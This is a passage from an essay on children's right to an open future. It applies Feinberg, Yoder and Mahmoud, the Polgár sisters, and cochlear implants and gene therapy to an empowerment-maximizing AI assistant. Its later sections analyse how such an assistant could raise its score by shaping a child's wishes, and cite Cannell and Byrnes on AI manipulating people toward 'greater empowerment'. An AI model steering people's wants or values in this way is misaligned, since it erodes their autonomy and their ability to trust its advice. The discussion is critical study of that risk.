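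The Supreme Court has applied *Mahmoud* outside the curriculum. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), it let an injunction take effect against policies that allegedly barred schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition without the child's consent. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions*, 2026), the law professor L. Joe Dunman observes that the Court drew this parental right from a few of its own decisions, not from the text or history of the First Amendment.

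Under *Mahmoud*, a judge asks how schooling affects the religious development that parents intend for their child. The test does not require the judge to consider separately what the child might later want to do, which was Douglas's concern in 1972 and Feinberg's in 1980.

### Feinberg's case for an impartial education

Feinberg applied the idea of rights-in-trust to schooling. An education that prepares a child for only one way of life settles his occupation and religion before he is old enough to choose them, so it violates his rights even if his parents act out of love and he doesn't object. Feinberg recognized that parents have religious rights too, but he reluctantly gave the child's right priority when the two truly conflict. The state may then act as the child's trustee. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a paper in the philosophy of education, explains that such a trustee protects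 the child's rights partly against the child himself and partly against his parents.

Feinberg's main complaint about *Yoder* was that Burger assumed an answer to the question in dispute. If education is meant to prepare children for modern life, the state wins before the court hears any evidence, and if it is meant to prepare them for Amish life, the parents do. An impartial court would assume only that education should equip a child to choose whichever life best fits his native abilities and mature character. Feinberg wrote that a neutral state would ideally let the widest and most random assortment of influences work on the child, so that the adult's own values, talents and inclinations would do the most to determine how he lived.

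Feinberg was less decided about the narrow legal question, though this seems to count against the Amish. The difference between eight and ten years of school seemed almost trivial to him in a technologically complex society, since many careers are closed to people with either amount. He found it plausible that this small gain mattered less than the damage high school would do to the community's religious bonds. He added that, from a philosopher's point of view, an education that stops at 16 is severely limited.

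In a master's thesis, Murdoch agrees that adults should preserve a child's autonomy but objects that Feinberg gives no ethical grounds for valuing self-determination. Without such grounds, critics can say that an open future only serves selfishness, or that it treats every way of life as equally good. An Amish father could well make this complaint, because if the point of life is to obey God, it's hard to see why having many other options would make an obedient life any better.

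### A self that upbringing helps to make

Feinberg's right applies until the child is "a fully formed self-determining adult", in the wording Millum quotes. Feinberg saw a circularity in self-determination, because a self-determining adult must already have a self that does the determining. The adult can't have made that self on his own, because he would have needed an earlier self to do it, and an earlier one before that.

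The child's own good raises the same difficulty. Feinberg thought a person's good consists largely of self-fulfillment, meaning the development and use of his strongest talents and inclinations. But parents strengthen some inclinations and let others fade, so they help create the self they are trying to fulfill. A father can't first find out what would fulfill his son and then raise him accordingly, because the answer depends partly on how he raises him.

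Feinberg's solution was to deny that a self begins at any particular moment. A newborn already has a temperament and some inherited leanings. A toddler shapes herself a little through what she reaches for and refuses, and a ten-year-old shapes herself a good deal more. At each stage, a partly formed self and the influences around it produce a slightly more formed one, so nobody has to make himself from nothing. The child's share in this process grows until adulthood, and parents can help by developing the tendencies the child already shows.

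That resolves the infinite regress but leaves open how much influence is too much. Frieda Yoder's objection to high school came from fifteen years of Amish upbringing and her own response to it. A suburban girl's wish to attend would also have come from her upbringing and her response to it. In the Maryland case, a student asked the school board to let students like her opt out on religious grounds. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, one board member later wondered how far she was "parroting dogma" learned from her parents. On Feinberg's account, almost any child's views come partly from her parents, and the same would have been true of a classmate who spoke in favor of the books.

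A child's natural tendencies are also an uncertain guide, because many appear only when something brings them out. A child who never gets to play a piano won't discover a talent for it. Parents who cultivate only the tendencies they can see will mostly cultivate those that their own way of life has brought out, whether they are professors or Amish farmers.

### Whether schooling for choice is neutral

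In *Democratic Autonomy and Religious Freedom* (1996), Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro argued against the *Yoder* decision without relying on how many options a child has. They argued that religious freedom lets a person live by his own faith, but a father has no right to practice his religion through his son, because parental authority exists for the child's sake. The son needs to be able to think critically about how to live, and to know enough about the world to do so. Other citizens also have a stake in his education, because he will be entitled to vote on matters that affect everyone, even though many Amish people stay out of politics. On their view, the parents' fear that high school would draw their children away is a reason for suspicion, because it suggests that the Amish way of life depends on children not examining it too closely.

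The political theorist William Galston defended the decision. In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), he argued that the purpose of a liberal state is to let people with deeply different ways of life live side by side. A state that makes every child learn to question inherited beliefs takes the side of those who think an examined life is best, and some communities can't survive that. But he also argued that people must have a real chance to leave, which requires that they know about alternatives, can assess them, haven't been brainwashed, and are fit to take part in some other way of life. The last requirement brings him partway to Feinberg's position. An Amish carpenter who leaves can find work easily enough, but a girl trained only for an Amish household may not.

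Shelley Burtt, another political theorist, defended religious parents by appealing to their children's interests. She argued in *Religious Parents, Secular Schools* (1994) that children have moral and spiritual needs, and that parents who ask for a religious education are usually trying to meet them. She also denied that critical thought requires distance from a tradition. A boy who knows scripture and the arguments about its meaning well has standards for judging what he hears from classmates and advertisers. Someone with many options but no standards isn't obviously more autonomous.

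Galston and Burtt both question whether schooling for choice is neutral. High school adds career options, but it also teaches students to compare themselves with others and to treat an occupation as a form of self-expression. These habits may make it harder to live in a community where people expect to give way to one another. The Amish way of life is also not among the options in the wider society, even though that society offers far more ways of life than an Amish community does.

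Supporters of schooling can reply that the loss from staying in school is easier to repair than the loss from leaving, since a man who has studied algebra can still become a farmer. This is a good argument about knowledge but a weaker one about membership in the Amish community. A young man who left school at 14 can take classes at 20, but outsiders seldom join the Amish, and someone who missed an Amish adolescence may have trouble making up for it later.

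### Counting a fourteen-year-old's options

An empowerment objective seems to offer a way around this dispute, since an assistant could work out whether two more years of school would raise a boy's eventual control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an Amish boy who leaves school at 14 is certain to be able to enter any of 12 occupations in the wider society, and that he could instead follow 8 of them as a member of the church. Two more years of school would add 4 outside occupations, but he would miss part of his Amish training, and his chance of succeeding in any Amish life he tried would fall from 100% to 70%. The wait until adulthood is the same in each case, so we can leave out the discount.

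Goal-based power adds up the squares of his chances and takes the logarithm. If a goal consists of an occupation together with membership or non-membership, he has 20 sure goals without the extra schooling. With it, he has 16 sure goals and 8 doubtful ones:

$$\log_2 20 = 4.322 \qquad\qquad \log_2\left(16 + 8 \times 0.7^2\right) = 4.316$$

The two scores are almost equal. School scores higher only if his chance of succeeding in Amish life stays above about 71%. The assistant could in principle settle this with evidence about what happens to Amish teenagers who attend high school.

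Evidence can't settle how to divide his possible lives into goals, and the division has a much larger effect on the result. The table below compares different lists of goals for the same boy and school.

| What the list counts as different | Leaves at 14 | Two more years | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether he is Amish | 1.00 bits | 0.58 bits | Leaving |
| Only his occupation | 3.58 bits | 4.00 bits | School |
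| Occupation and membership | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits | Leaving, by 0.006 |
| The same, with each Amish life split into three | 5.17 bits | 4.79 bits | Leaving |
| The same, with each outside life split into three | 5.46 bits | 5.70 bits | School |

The splits in the last two rows are easy to justify. A member can farm in any of several settlements with different rules about technology, and an accountant can live in a city, a suburb or a small town. Splitting every life into three versions raises both scores by 1.58 bits and leaves the comparison unchanged. The comparison changes only when someone describes one side in more detail than the other.

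An engineer would probably do just that. A natural starting point for a list of adult goals would be the US government's standard classification of occupations, which has 23 major groups and 867 detailed occupations. It separates many kinds of engineer but doesn't distinguish an Amish farmer from any other farmer. An Amish bishop who wrote the list would probably make the opposite error. Feinberg's complaint about Burger applies here in another form. Burger openly assumed a goal for education, so anyone could object to it. The list of goals has a similar effect, but it sits inside a program that appears neutral about how the boy should live.

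The assistant could settle the division by counting two outcomes as different only if the agent can tell them apart, as Klyubin and colleagues' original, sensor-based definition suggests. At 14 the boy can distinguish many kinds of Amish life but probably can't say how an actuary's day differs from an accountant's, so counting only the differences he perceives would favor leaving school. The assistant could instead use the perceptions of the adult he will become, but these depend on whether he stays in school. This is Feinberg's circle again, and his answer that a self can take shape gradually, with no clear starting point, is less helpful here because an assistant comparing two scores needs a definite list of outcomes.

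The exponent also makes unlikely goals count for very little. If school gives the boy a 1% chance of becoming an astronaut, that goal adds 0.0001 to the sum. A thousand careers with the same chance would add 0.1, a tenth as much as one certain occupation. Douglas's examples would therefore add little unless the assistant expected the boy to stay in school long past 16 and do well there.

The formula also leaves out changes in what the boy wants, which worried both the Amish parents and their critics. To work out his chance of attaining a goal, the assistant supposes that he has the goal and predicts how well he would do. If high school leaves him just as able to live as an Amish farmer but no longer willing to, his power in bits doesn't fall. The formula therefore misses the harm that Alito described, a threat to a child's beliefs, but counts the one that Sotomayor described, because a boy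 who spends those years in a classroom may never learn the work.

The same indifference also helps the parents, because an upbringing that keeps a boy from ever wanting to leave doesn't lower his measured empowerment, provided that he could manage outside if he did want to. The measure may also miss his ignorance, since when the assistant supposes that the boy wants to be an oceanographer, it also supposes that he has heard of oceanographers. The measure therefore omits Galston's requirement that people know about their alternatives, unless a developer writes it into the model of the boy's behavior.

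Another difficulty arises when many families get the same advice. Suppose the boy's chance of succeeding in Amish life would fall only to 80%. School then scores 4.40 bits, compared with 4.32 for leaving, so the assistant recommends school. If every Amish family gets and follows this advice, the community may not survive. The sociologist John Hostetler testified in *Yoder* that compulsory high school would eventually destroy it. With no community left to join, each child would have only the 16 outside occupations, or 4.00 bits, which is less than the 4.32 they would have had if none of them had gone. An assistant that considers one child at a time would miss this. Heitzig and Potham's objective covers a whole population, so it could account for the effect, but only if the model predicts how a community declines. The calculation could then include Galston's case for diversity, as a benefit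 to the children who might want that way of life.

### Asking for more than Feinberg did

On the narrow question in *Yoder*, the objective can give an answer close to Feinberg's. It makes neither Amish nor modern life the goal of education, and it can count the weakening of the community as a loss to the child himself. Feinberg thought the two extra years of school opened very few careers. If they add only one occupation to the boy's 12, leaving school scores higher when staying would reduce his chance of succeeding in Amish life to below about 94%.

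An assistant would also consider arrangements that neither side defended in court. Before the trial, the families' lawyer proposed a plan already used in Pennsylvania, in which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and worked at home the rest of the time. Wisconsin's superintendent of schools rejected it because it would not give the children an education substantially equivalent to that of other schools in the area. If three hours a week added two outside occupations and did not harm the boy's Amish training, he would have 22 sure goals, or 4.46 bits. That is more than either leaving school or attending full time would give him, so the assistant would recommend the plan.

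But Feinberg could call a difference trivial and leave the decision to the parents. The formula counts even a small gain, and it includes the parents' wish to raise their son in their faith only as part of the parents' own power. It also gives the assistant no reason to stop favoring more school at 16, when Wisconsin's law stopped requiring it. If another year of chemistry adds more to the boy's options than it takes away, the assistant favors it, and it makes the same comparison the following year. Probably no one could keep a child's options at their maximum, but an assistant with this objective would still try.

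Maximizing empowerment would also require more of families with no ties to the Amish. A 14-year-old girl in Milwaukee has almost no chance of living as a member of an Amish church, and learning Pennsylvania Dutch and spending her summers on a farm would improve that chance. Under Feinberg's right, she has no complaint if her parents send her to swimming lessons instead, because they have closed nothing that was open to her. The formula treats an option her parents never opened the same as one they closed, so the assistant would compare the farm with the swimming lessons and recommend whichever added more bits.

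## The Polgár sisters: early specialization, and who forms a child's wishes

The girl in Milwaukee can't swim during the hours she spends on Pennsylvania Dutch. An assistant trying to keep her future open would have to decide whether to spread her time over many pursuits or put most of it into a few. In Budapest in the 1970s and 1980s, László and Klára Polgár put most of their three daughters' time into chess.

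László, an educational psychologist, believed that upbringing produces geniuses and set out to test this on his own children. The parents taught the girls at home and trained them in chess, mainly from the age of five, according to The Cinemaholic's *Susan and Sofia Polgár*. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Bringing Up Genius* describes a modest household, skeptical Communist authorities and practice that often took eight hours a day. László said he would raise his daughters to be men's world champions when only one of them, Zsuzsa (now known as Susan), had been born, according to the newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó (1989).

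The sisters came closer to the men's world championship than almost anyone had expected, though none of them won it. In 1988 Susan, Sofia and Judit, aged 19, 14 and 12, were three of the four players on the Hungarian team that won the women's Chess Olympiad ahead of the previously unbeaten Soviet Union. Susan became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, and later women's world champion. Sofia became an international master, one title lower. Judit became a grandmaster at 15 and beat Garry Kasparov in a rapid game in 2002. By 2005 she was eighth in the world, with a rating of 2735, according to a profile on Chess in Translation.

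Susan has said she found the chess set herself at about four and liked the pieces as toys. In a well-known family story, László found Sofia at a chessboard in the middle of the night and told her to leave the pieces alone, and she answered that they wouldn't leave her alone. Susan and Judit have both defended their upbringing in interviews and described it as happy. But Chess Daily News' *The Grandmaster Experiment* calls the home a "chess cocoon" and compares László to the autocratic father of the tennis players Serena and Venus Williams.

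One family is weak evidence about upbringing. There was no control group, as The Chronicle of Higher Education points out, and the sisters got their genes as well as their lessons from their parents. If the plan had failed, hardly anyone would have heard of it. The case is more useful as a test of what an open future could mean, because the parents closed off so many options so early and the daughters still ended up with lives that many people would envy.

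### Why nobody can keep every option open

The philosopher Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that parents can't keep a child's future maximally open and shouldn't try. One of her reasons is that some careers are open only to people who started young and practiced hard, so a child who tries a little of everything loses the chance to pursue them. Waiting to choose also closes options, though this is harder to notice. If the Polgárs had waited until Judit was old enough to choose chess for herself, she could still have played, but she would almost certainly not have been a grandmaster at 15.

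Mills also argued that no upbringing is neutral. A child whose parents take her to a church one week and a mosque the next learns what it is like to visit religions, which is different from growing up in one. Years of sampling may teach her that she can drop any commitment when it becomes difficult. Parents who offer a wide choice of activities are therefore passing on a particular way of life too. Mills also objected to treating childhood as preparation. A seven-year-old's soccer game is worthwhile because she enjoys it at the time, whether or not it keeps any option open.

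Mianna Lotz replied in 2006 that a right to an open future need not be a right to as many options as possible. She argued that parents have to help a child develop the capacity to run her own life and must not try to close off her choices, but may still share what they love with her. Mills's point about depth doesn't count against this version, because parents don't have to keep every career open. Whether the Polgár parents met this standard depends on what else the girls learned. Sofia later turned largely to art and Susan to teaching chess, so their training had not made them unfit for anything but competition. Their success also brought them money and travel, which most Hungarians of the time lacked. A girl who failed at chess after the same childhood would have had neither to fall back on.

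Lotz's version leaves open which choices parents must not foreclose. Feinberg's method was to work out what a child needs by reasoning backward from an adult's rights. Joseph Millum, whose three readings of the right appeared earlier, objects that most of these adult rights only forbid interference. An adult has a right to play the violin, which means that others may not stop her, but nobody has to make her a violinist. It doesn't follow that her parents owed her lessons at five. If they did, it must be for another reason, such as her interest in a good life, and that interest then determines which lessons matter.

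An empowerment objective appears to supply the missing derivation because it defines exactly what to count and maximize, but the result depends on which measure the assistant uses.

### What the measures reward

Goal-based power is higher when a person can reach her goals reliably, so it can favor specializing. Suppose a girl can always have an ordinary job, and training could also prepare her for any of four demanding careers (the numbers are invented). If all her training goes into one career, she is certain to be able to enter it. She can then reach two goals with certainty, which gives her 1 bit of power. If she divides her training equally among the four, her score depends on how likely a quarter of the training is to prepare her for each career.

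| How her chance grows with training | Chance in each of four careers | Goal-based power: four careers | Goal-based power: one career |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to it | 25% | 0.32 bits | 1.00 bits |
| As its square root | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| As its fourth root | 71% | 1.58 bits | 1.00 bits |

In the first row, each of the four careers adds $0.25^2$, or 0.0625, to the sum, so together they add a quarter of what one certain career adds. With an exponent of 2, breadth scores higher only if the benefit of practice grows more slowly than the square root of the amount of practice. With an exponent just above 1, which Heitzig and Potham's conditions also allow, breadth would score higher whenever the benefit of extra practice diminished noticeably.

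They chose an exponent of 2 mainly for a kind of symmetry. If chance picks among $k$ equally likely outcomes whatever a person does, they want her score to be as far below zero as it would be above zero if she could choose the outcome herself, and only an exponent of 2 gives this. Some exponent has to be chosen, and this is a reasonable way to choose it, but it doesn't help decide whether a six-year-old should take up a second instrument.

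The assistant's recommendation also depends on the level of achievement in the list of goals. A child can learn to enjoy chess in a few months, and further practice adds little to that enjoyment. Becoming a grandmaster is nearly impossible on an hour a week, so most of the benefit of practice toward that goal comes late. The assistant therefore recommends variety if the list includes "plays for pleasure", but if it includes "plays at world level", the assistant may recommend something like the Polgárs' timetable, at least for a child likely to succeed.

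Klyubin's measure doesn't favor depth in this way, because it is calculated as if everyone already used their actions perfectly. Suppose a chess opponent always answers a given position with the same move. A beginner then has the same legal moves as Judit Polgár, and the same sequences of moves would take her to the same final positions. By this measure the two have equal empowerment in the game, despite Judit's thousands of hours of practice.

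In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell noticed the same problem in another setting. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive measure of empowerment counts the money as already ours. He suggested counting only what a mind with realistic limits could work out how to do. Under the naive measure, buying a piano raises a child's empowerment but piano lessons don't. Cannell's correction makes skill count, and the assistant again has to know how much practice each skill takes.

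### Evidence on early specialization

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, combined 19 datasets covering 34,839 adults at international level, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, composers and chess players. Outstanding children and outstanding adults were mostly different people. In sports, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors did not do so as seniors, and 72% of those who competed internationally as seniors had not done so as juniors. In chess, around nine in ten of the world's top-ten players under 14 and top-ten adult players were also different people.

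Junior athletes who did better than other juniors had started their main sport earlier and practiced it more. But world-class adult athletes had started later than national-class ones and had practiced their main sport less. They had practiced other sports more, by about half a standard deviation, spending an average of nine years of childhood and adolescence in two of them. The difference was similar in science, where Nobel laureates had worked and studied in more fields than winners of national prizes, and somewhat smaller among opera composers. *What Makes a Champion?*, an earlier meta-analysis of 6,096 athletes, including 772 of the world's best, had reached the same conclusion for sports.

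The evidence from chess itself is thin. Güllich and colleagues compared 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three with nine who had peaked between fourth and tenth. The first group's peak rating was 48 points higher, but its rating at age 14 was 62 points lower. The sample is small, and the review gives no figure for how widely any of the players had practiced outside chess, so it can't show whether Judit would have done better with fewer hours at the board.

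A more general problem with using these comparisons to advise a parent is that they include only the best and nearly best adults, and leave out everyone who practiced hard and reached neither level. Suppose that of 10,000 children who specialize early, 5 become world-class and 100 national-class, while of 10,000 who practice several things, 4 become world-class and 20 national-class. Specializing would give a child a better chance of reaching either level. Yet 44% of the world-class adults would have had a broad childhood, compared with 17% of the national-class ones, so a researcher who compared only these two groups would find that breadth goes with reaching the very top. The figures are invented, but they show that the reversal could appear even if early specialization helped every child who tried it.

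The review reports that, in countries with good records, athletes who reached international junior championships were 49 times as likely as all others to reach senior ones. They were still a minority of senior internationals, because the others far outnumbered them. An assistant estimating one child's chances needs to know how likely children who practice a certain way are to succeed, but the review mostly reports how those who succeeded had practiced as children.

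Two of the explanations that Güllich and colleagues propose matter more for an open future than the medals do. One is that trying several disciplines makes a person more likely to find one that suits her. The other is that breadth limits the risk of burnout, injury, or being stuck in something she has stopped enjoying. Both benefit even a child who will never be exceptional at anything. The review recommends only about two additional disciplines.

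### Goods that belong to childhood

Mills's last objection was that a child is already living part of her life, and several philosophers have since described what might be good about that part. Samantha Brennan argues that unstructured play and a young child's complete trust in her parents are good for her whether or not they help her later. Anca Gheaus thinks many such goods would enrich adult lives too, but that children have much easier access to them. Patrick Tomlin contrasts the view that children are like saplings, small adults-to-be for whom the same things are good as for adults, with the view that they are like caterpillars, with goods of their own that disappear when they grow up.

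International law gives this idea some support. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognizes a right to play, and the UN committee that interprets the convention values play partly for its benefits to health and development, but also for the pleasure it gives children at the time. *Child-centred care in practice*, a study of Chilean hospitals, describes play as a specific good of childhood.

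An assistant that gives adult years more weight in total could trade away much of this. Under the plain weighted sum from the stair-gate example, with a yearly factor of 0.99, an assistant comparing a childhood from 5 to 18 with sixty years of adulthood would accept halving the child's possible outcomes for all thirteen years in return for about 24% more outcomes as an adult. The smoothed formula protects the child's power during childhood much better, but Brennan and Gheaus are describing something other than power.

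The empowerment measures count what a person could bring about, so a child who could play outside every afternoon but never does scores the same as one who plays until dark. Some goods of childhood depend on having little control. A six-year-old is carefree partly because somebody else decides about dinner, money and the future. An assistant that gave her a say in these decisions would give her more control now, but might also leave her with more to worry about. On the caterpillar picture, no later gain makes up for a loss of this kind. On Gheaus's view, an adult might recover some of it but would have to give up much more for it, so postponing play until retirement is a bad choice even for someone who cares only about the whole life.

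For many children, eight hours of chess a day would sacrifice these goods. But if the story about Sofia at the chessboard is accurate, she was playing, in the ordinary sense of the word. Whether practice replaces play depends largely on whether the child wants to practice, and the Polgár parents had a great deal of influence over whether their daughters wanted to.

### Where a child's wishes come from

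Before his two younger daughters were born, László had already decided that his children would excel. Susan had some part in choosing the subject, because she discovered the chess set, but the adults around her decided which discoveries to encourage. By the time she could say that she wanted to be a chess player, they had helped form that wish. This is Feinberg's circle of self-formation, and it makes the sisters' approval of their upbringing hard to weigh, since an upbringing that makes someone love chess will also tend to make her grateful for it.

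A parent can follow the inclinations a child already shows, as Feinberg suggested, but an assistant with an empowerment objective has no particular reason to do so, and it may have reasons to change them. As in the Amish example, goal-based power doesn't fall just because a boy stops wanting something he could still attain. But what people want affects what they do, and therefore how much power they have later. A teenager who likes saving money will have more options at thirty than one who likes spending it.

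Heitzig and Potham's assistant forms no beliefs about what a person actually wants, so it has limited reason to change her wants. It does have reason to influence how she pursues her goals. Its designers point out that if a person chooses more reliably in some circumstances than in others, the assistant will prefer those circumstances. With a child, this would mean training her to be deliberate and act less on habit or impulse. Most parents try to do the same, though few want a child who is never impulsive.

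They also suggest a middle course for later research, in which the assistant would learn what a person seems to want and weight each goal by how likely she is to have it. Applied to a child, this creates a stronger incentive to shape her wishes. Suppose a girl is certain to succeed at chess and has a 30% chance at oceanography, and the assistant thinks she is equally likely to want either. If it persuades her until it thinks there is a 90% chance that she wants chess, her weighted score rises by 0.74 bits, although she has learned nothing and has no new careers open to her. The assistant could avoid this by always using her current wishes, but nobody would want it to plan a four-year-old's life around those.

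Cannell expected an empowering AI to influence people, because "using some clever words to influence humans towards greater future empowerment" looked like an easy gain. He wrote that if human minds later became the main limit on human power, the AI would also aim to change them. He thought such changes would probably serve people's long-term interests.

One commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argued that an AI that cared only about a person's power would prefer that she end up wanting power for its own sake, whatever she wanted at the start. Cannell replied that the AI would have no incentive to change her long-term aims, because it would be helping her achieve them, whatever they were. He conceded that it might want to change her discount rate to match its own.

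For an adult with settled aims, that may be a modest concession. A small child has few long-term aims for the AI to leave alone, and her discount rate is among the things upbringing changes most. Parents teach children to wait for dessert, save pocket money and finish homework before playing. An assistant that looked sixty years ahead would take these lessons much further. It would choose chess for her only if chess was the best route to money, contacts and general skill. It would more likely raise a healthy, patient, well-connected girl who disliked commitment. People could see that László wanted champions, and could object. A preference for flexibility is easier to mistake for having no plan for her at all, which was Mills's complaint about neutral upbringings.

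### Counsel, manipulation and ordinary parents

One remedy is to let the assistant inform and advise a child but forbid it to manipulate her. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody knows how to build this distinction into an AI, and that there may be no principled distinction to build in. He is writing about a possible future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, and offers no view on today's chatbots.

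His explanation starts with the ordinary view that a person's free will causes her actions but has no causes itself. We say that she chose an action if it traces back to her own will, and that someone manipulated her if it traces back to his. But every wish has causes in a person's biology, circumstances and past conversations, and the better an AI can model her, the more of these causes it can see and use. We also tend to call influence "counsel" when we like the result and "manipulation" when we don't. An AI that shared this habit could influence people heavily while classing all of it as helpful advice.

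Byrnes then considers possible definitions. Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, had suggested as a stopgap that an AI should avoid changing people's values from what they would be if it did nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts change what people want. Another option is to compare a person's wishes with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite outcome and sees no way to train an AI to aim at it. A third would have the AI provide information without caring what anyone concludes from it. He thinks such an AI would explain things badly, because a good teacher notices confusion and works out how to clear it up.

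All of these definitions work less well for a child than for an adult. Nobody can compare a girl's values with those she would have had without any upbringing, because without one she would hardly have developed values at all. Nor is there a single set of conclusions she would reach after long reflection, because the different adults she might become would disagree. A good chess coach cares whether his pupils come to like the game, but the same concern can lead a father to choose his daughters' lives for them.

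Several readers thought Byrnes was too pessimistic. One pointed out that some cases are clear, and that people can agree in advance to let a therapist or coach change them. Another replied that some of those people later feel manipulated. A young child can't give this kind of agreement. Asking her as a grown woman whether she approves has the same flaw Byrnes sees in judging brainwashing by hindsight, because successful brainwashing also produces approval.

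In the same discussion, Cannell accepted that an AI aiming at human empowerment might find that manipulating people was the best way to increase their long-term potential. He said that any approach to aligning AI faces this trade-off, and that it comes up in a more mundane form between parents and children.

The comparison with parents counts partly in his favor. Parents have no definition of manipulation either, yet most raise children without doing anything we would call manipulation. They know that it is wrong to frighten a child with lies, cut her off from people who disagree, or withdraw affection when she loses at chess. These judgments are about methods, so parents can make them without knowing what the child would have wanted if left alone. An engineer could write similar rules for an assistant. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that an AI should influence beliefs mainly on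 questions people have asked it, without planning for what they will do as a result, and should state any wider concern openly. Under that rule, an assistant could teach a girl a chess opening when she asked for one, but could not arrange her week so that she would love chess by the age of ten. It would be a less effective coach than László, and many parents would prefer it for that reason.

But ordinary upbringing is tolerable largely because parents aren't very good at shaping what their children want. They misjudge what will persuade a child, get tired, and contradict each other. Grandparents, friends and teachers influence the child in other ways, and the child resists. László controlled more of his daughters' surroundings than most fathers can, yet Sofia gave up competing seriously while Judit reached the world's top ten. An assistant that could predict a child well would lack most of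 these weaknesses. If it worked in millions of homes with the same objective, it would also influence children in much the same way in each. Parents who disagree with one another about how to live provide, without meaning to, some of the random mixture of influences that Feinberg wanted, and an assistant that nudged every child toward keeping her options open would reduce that mixture.

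## Cochlear implants and genetic tests: decisions that can and cannot wait

A family that regrets eight hours of chess a day can cut it to two next month, but other decisions about children are permanent. *Is selecting better than modifying?*, an article on gene editing, quotes Feinberg's view that irreversible decisions should wait until "the child reaches maturity and is legally capable of making them himself", a rule that assumes the choice will still exist by then.

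The decision about a cochlear implant may not be able to wait until a baby born deaf grows up. The implant, an electronic device that lets many deaf people hear speech, works best if surgeons insert it years before the child can have an opinion about it. A genetic test for Huntington's disease, which slowly destroys the brain, usually from middle age, can wait. If a child's father has the disease, a test to learn whether she inherited the gene will give the same result at 18 as at 8.

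### How long a deaf infant can wait

A cochlear implant bypasses damaged cells in the inner ear and sends signals along the auditory nerve. In *Hearing Parents' Voices*, Bradfield (2021) cites research showing that children who get an implant before 18 months perceive speech better and develop better spoken language than children who get one later. He describes the results of implantation after 36 months as compromised. The usual explanation is that the brain's hearing system adapts most easily in the first years of life. In one study he cites, children who had used an implant for ten years heard and spoke about as well as hearing children. In another, 75% of implanted children were in mainstream education by high school, and only 5% needed full-time support.

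No researcher would randomly assign babies to wait three years for an implant, so evidence on timing comes from families who chose implants at different ages. Those who chose them early may also have had an earlier diagnosis or more time for speech therapy. These differences could make a two-year wait look more harmful than it is, but they are unlikely to account for all the apparent harm of a seventeen-year wait.

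Cochlear implant surgery involves drilling into the skull, and its risks include infection, tinnitus and nerve damage. Years of adjustment and therapy follow. If the parents don't keep these up, the child may never speak fluently, and if nobody has taught her to sign, she may have no fluent language at all.

A few deaf children now have another option. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Otarmeni, the first gene therapy for inherited deafness, on April 23, 2026, according to HHS's *WTAS* (2026). It is for people with two faulty copies of the OTOF gene, whose inner ears detect sound but can't pass the signal on. Surgeons infuse a working copy of the gene into the inner ear, once per ear. The FDA relied on a trial of 24 children aged 10 months to 16 years, without a control group. Hearing improved in 80% of the 20 children whom the researchers could evaluate, and it doesn't improve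 without treatment. With longer follow-up, 42% reached normal hearing, according to UW Otolaryngology's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss*. The approval is provisional, and the manufacturer, Regeneron, may still have to show that the improvement lasts and that it helps children's speech. In August, a Milwaukee hospital became the first in the country to provide the approved therapy, treating two children, as WVBO-FM's *Children's Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026) reported.

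Only about 50 babies a year are born in the United States with this form of deafness (Xtalks, *Otarmeni Gene Therapy Wins Landmark Approval for Hearing Loss*). Treatments for other forms are further off. Sensorion dropped its own OTOF therapy in June because of the competition and turned to deafness caused by another gene, GJB2 (Jensen, 2026, *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*). French regulators have authorized a first trial, and the company hopes to treat the first patients in early 2027 (The Hearing Review, 2026, *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial*).

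Doctors can't give Otarmeni in an ear that already has a cochlear implant. Parents who chose implants for both ears a few years ago closed off a treatment that didn't yet exist. The parents of a baby with GJB2 deafness might wonder whether they are about to do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an implant now gives her an 80% chance of fluent speech. Waiting until she is three gives her a 95% chance if a gene therapy has arrived by then, and a 50% chance with a late implant if it hasn't. Waiting is better only if the therapy is more than two-thirds likely to arrive in time, and it can't be anywhere near that likely before the first trial has treated anyone. If a GJB2 therapy had the same restriction as Otarmeni, the parents could also choose an implant for one ear and leave the other free for the therapy.

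### Closing the hearing world or the Deaf one

Many deaf people don't see deafness as a medical problem. They use "Deaf", with a capital letter, for a community with its own signed language and culture, and some would like their children to belong to it. Davis (1997), in *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, considered deaf parents who ask a genetic counselor to help them have a deaf child. Counselors are trained to follow their clients' wishes, but most found this request deeply troubling. Davis argued that the parents' autonomy was in conflict with the child's future autonomy, and not with the child's welfare, as the counselors thought.

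This let counselors object without claiming that deaf people lead worse lives, because they only had to show that a deaf child would have fewer lives to choose from. In a passage Bradfield quotes, Davis writes that even someone fully at home in Deaf culture has a severely limited choice of marriage partners, people to talk to, and occupations. She grants that the same could be said of the Amish, but points out that Amish children can change their minds as adults and that many do.

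An American couple, both deaf women, chose a deaf sperm donor to make it more likely that their children, Jehanne and Gauvin, would be deaf. In *Deafness, culture, and choice*, Levy discusses the argument that deafness is a disadvantage only because society discriminates against deaf people, much as it does against black people. He agrees that captions, interpreters and email have helped, but doubts that any reform could remove every disadvantage, because so much of work, politics and friendship depends on speech. He also argues that the couple gained nothing by choosing deafness. Any baby who regularly sees sign language will learn it, so a hearing child of theirs would have grown up in both Deaf culture and the hearing world, and might have had a "maximally open future". He still thinks the women deserve compassion, since they had probably felt cut off from their own families as children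 and feared being cut off from a hearing child in the same way.

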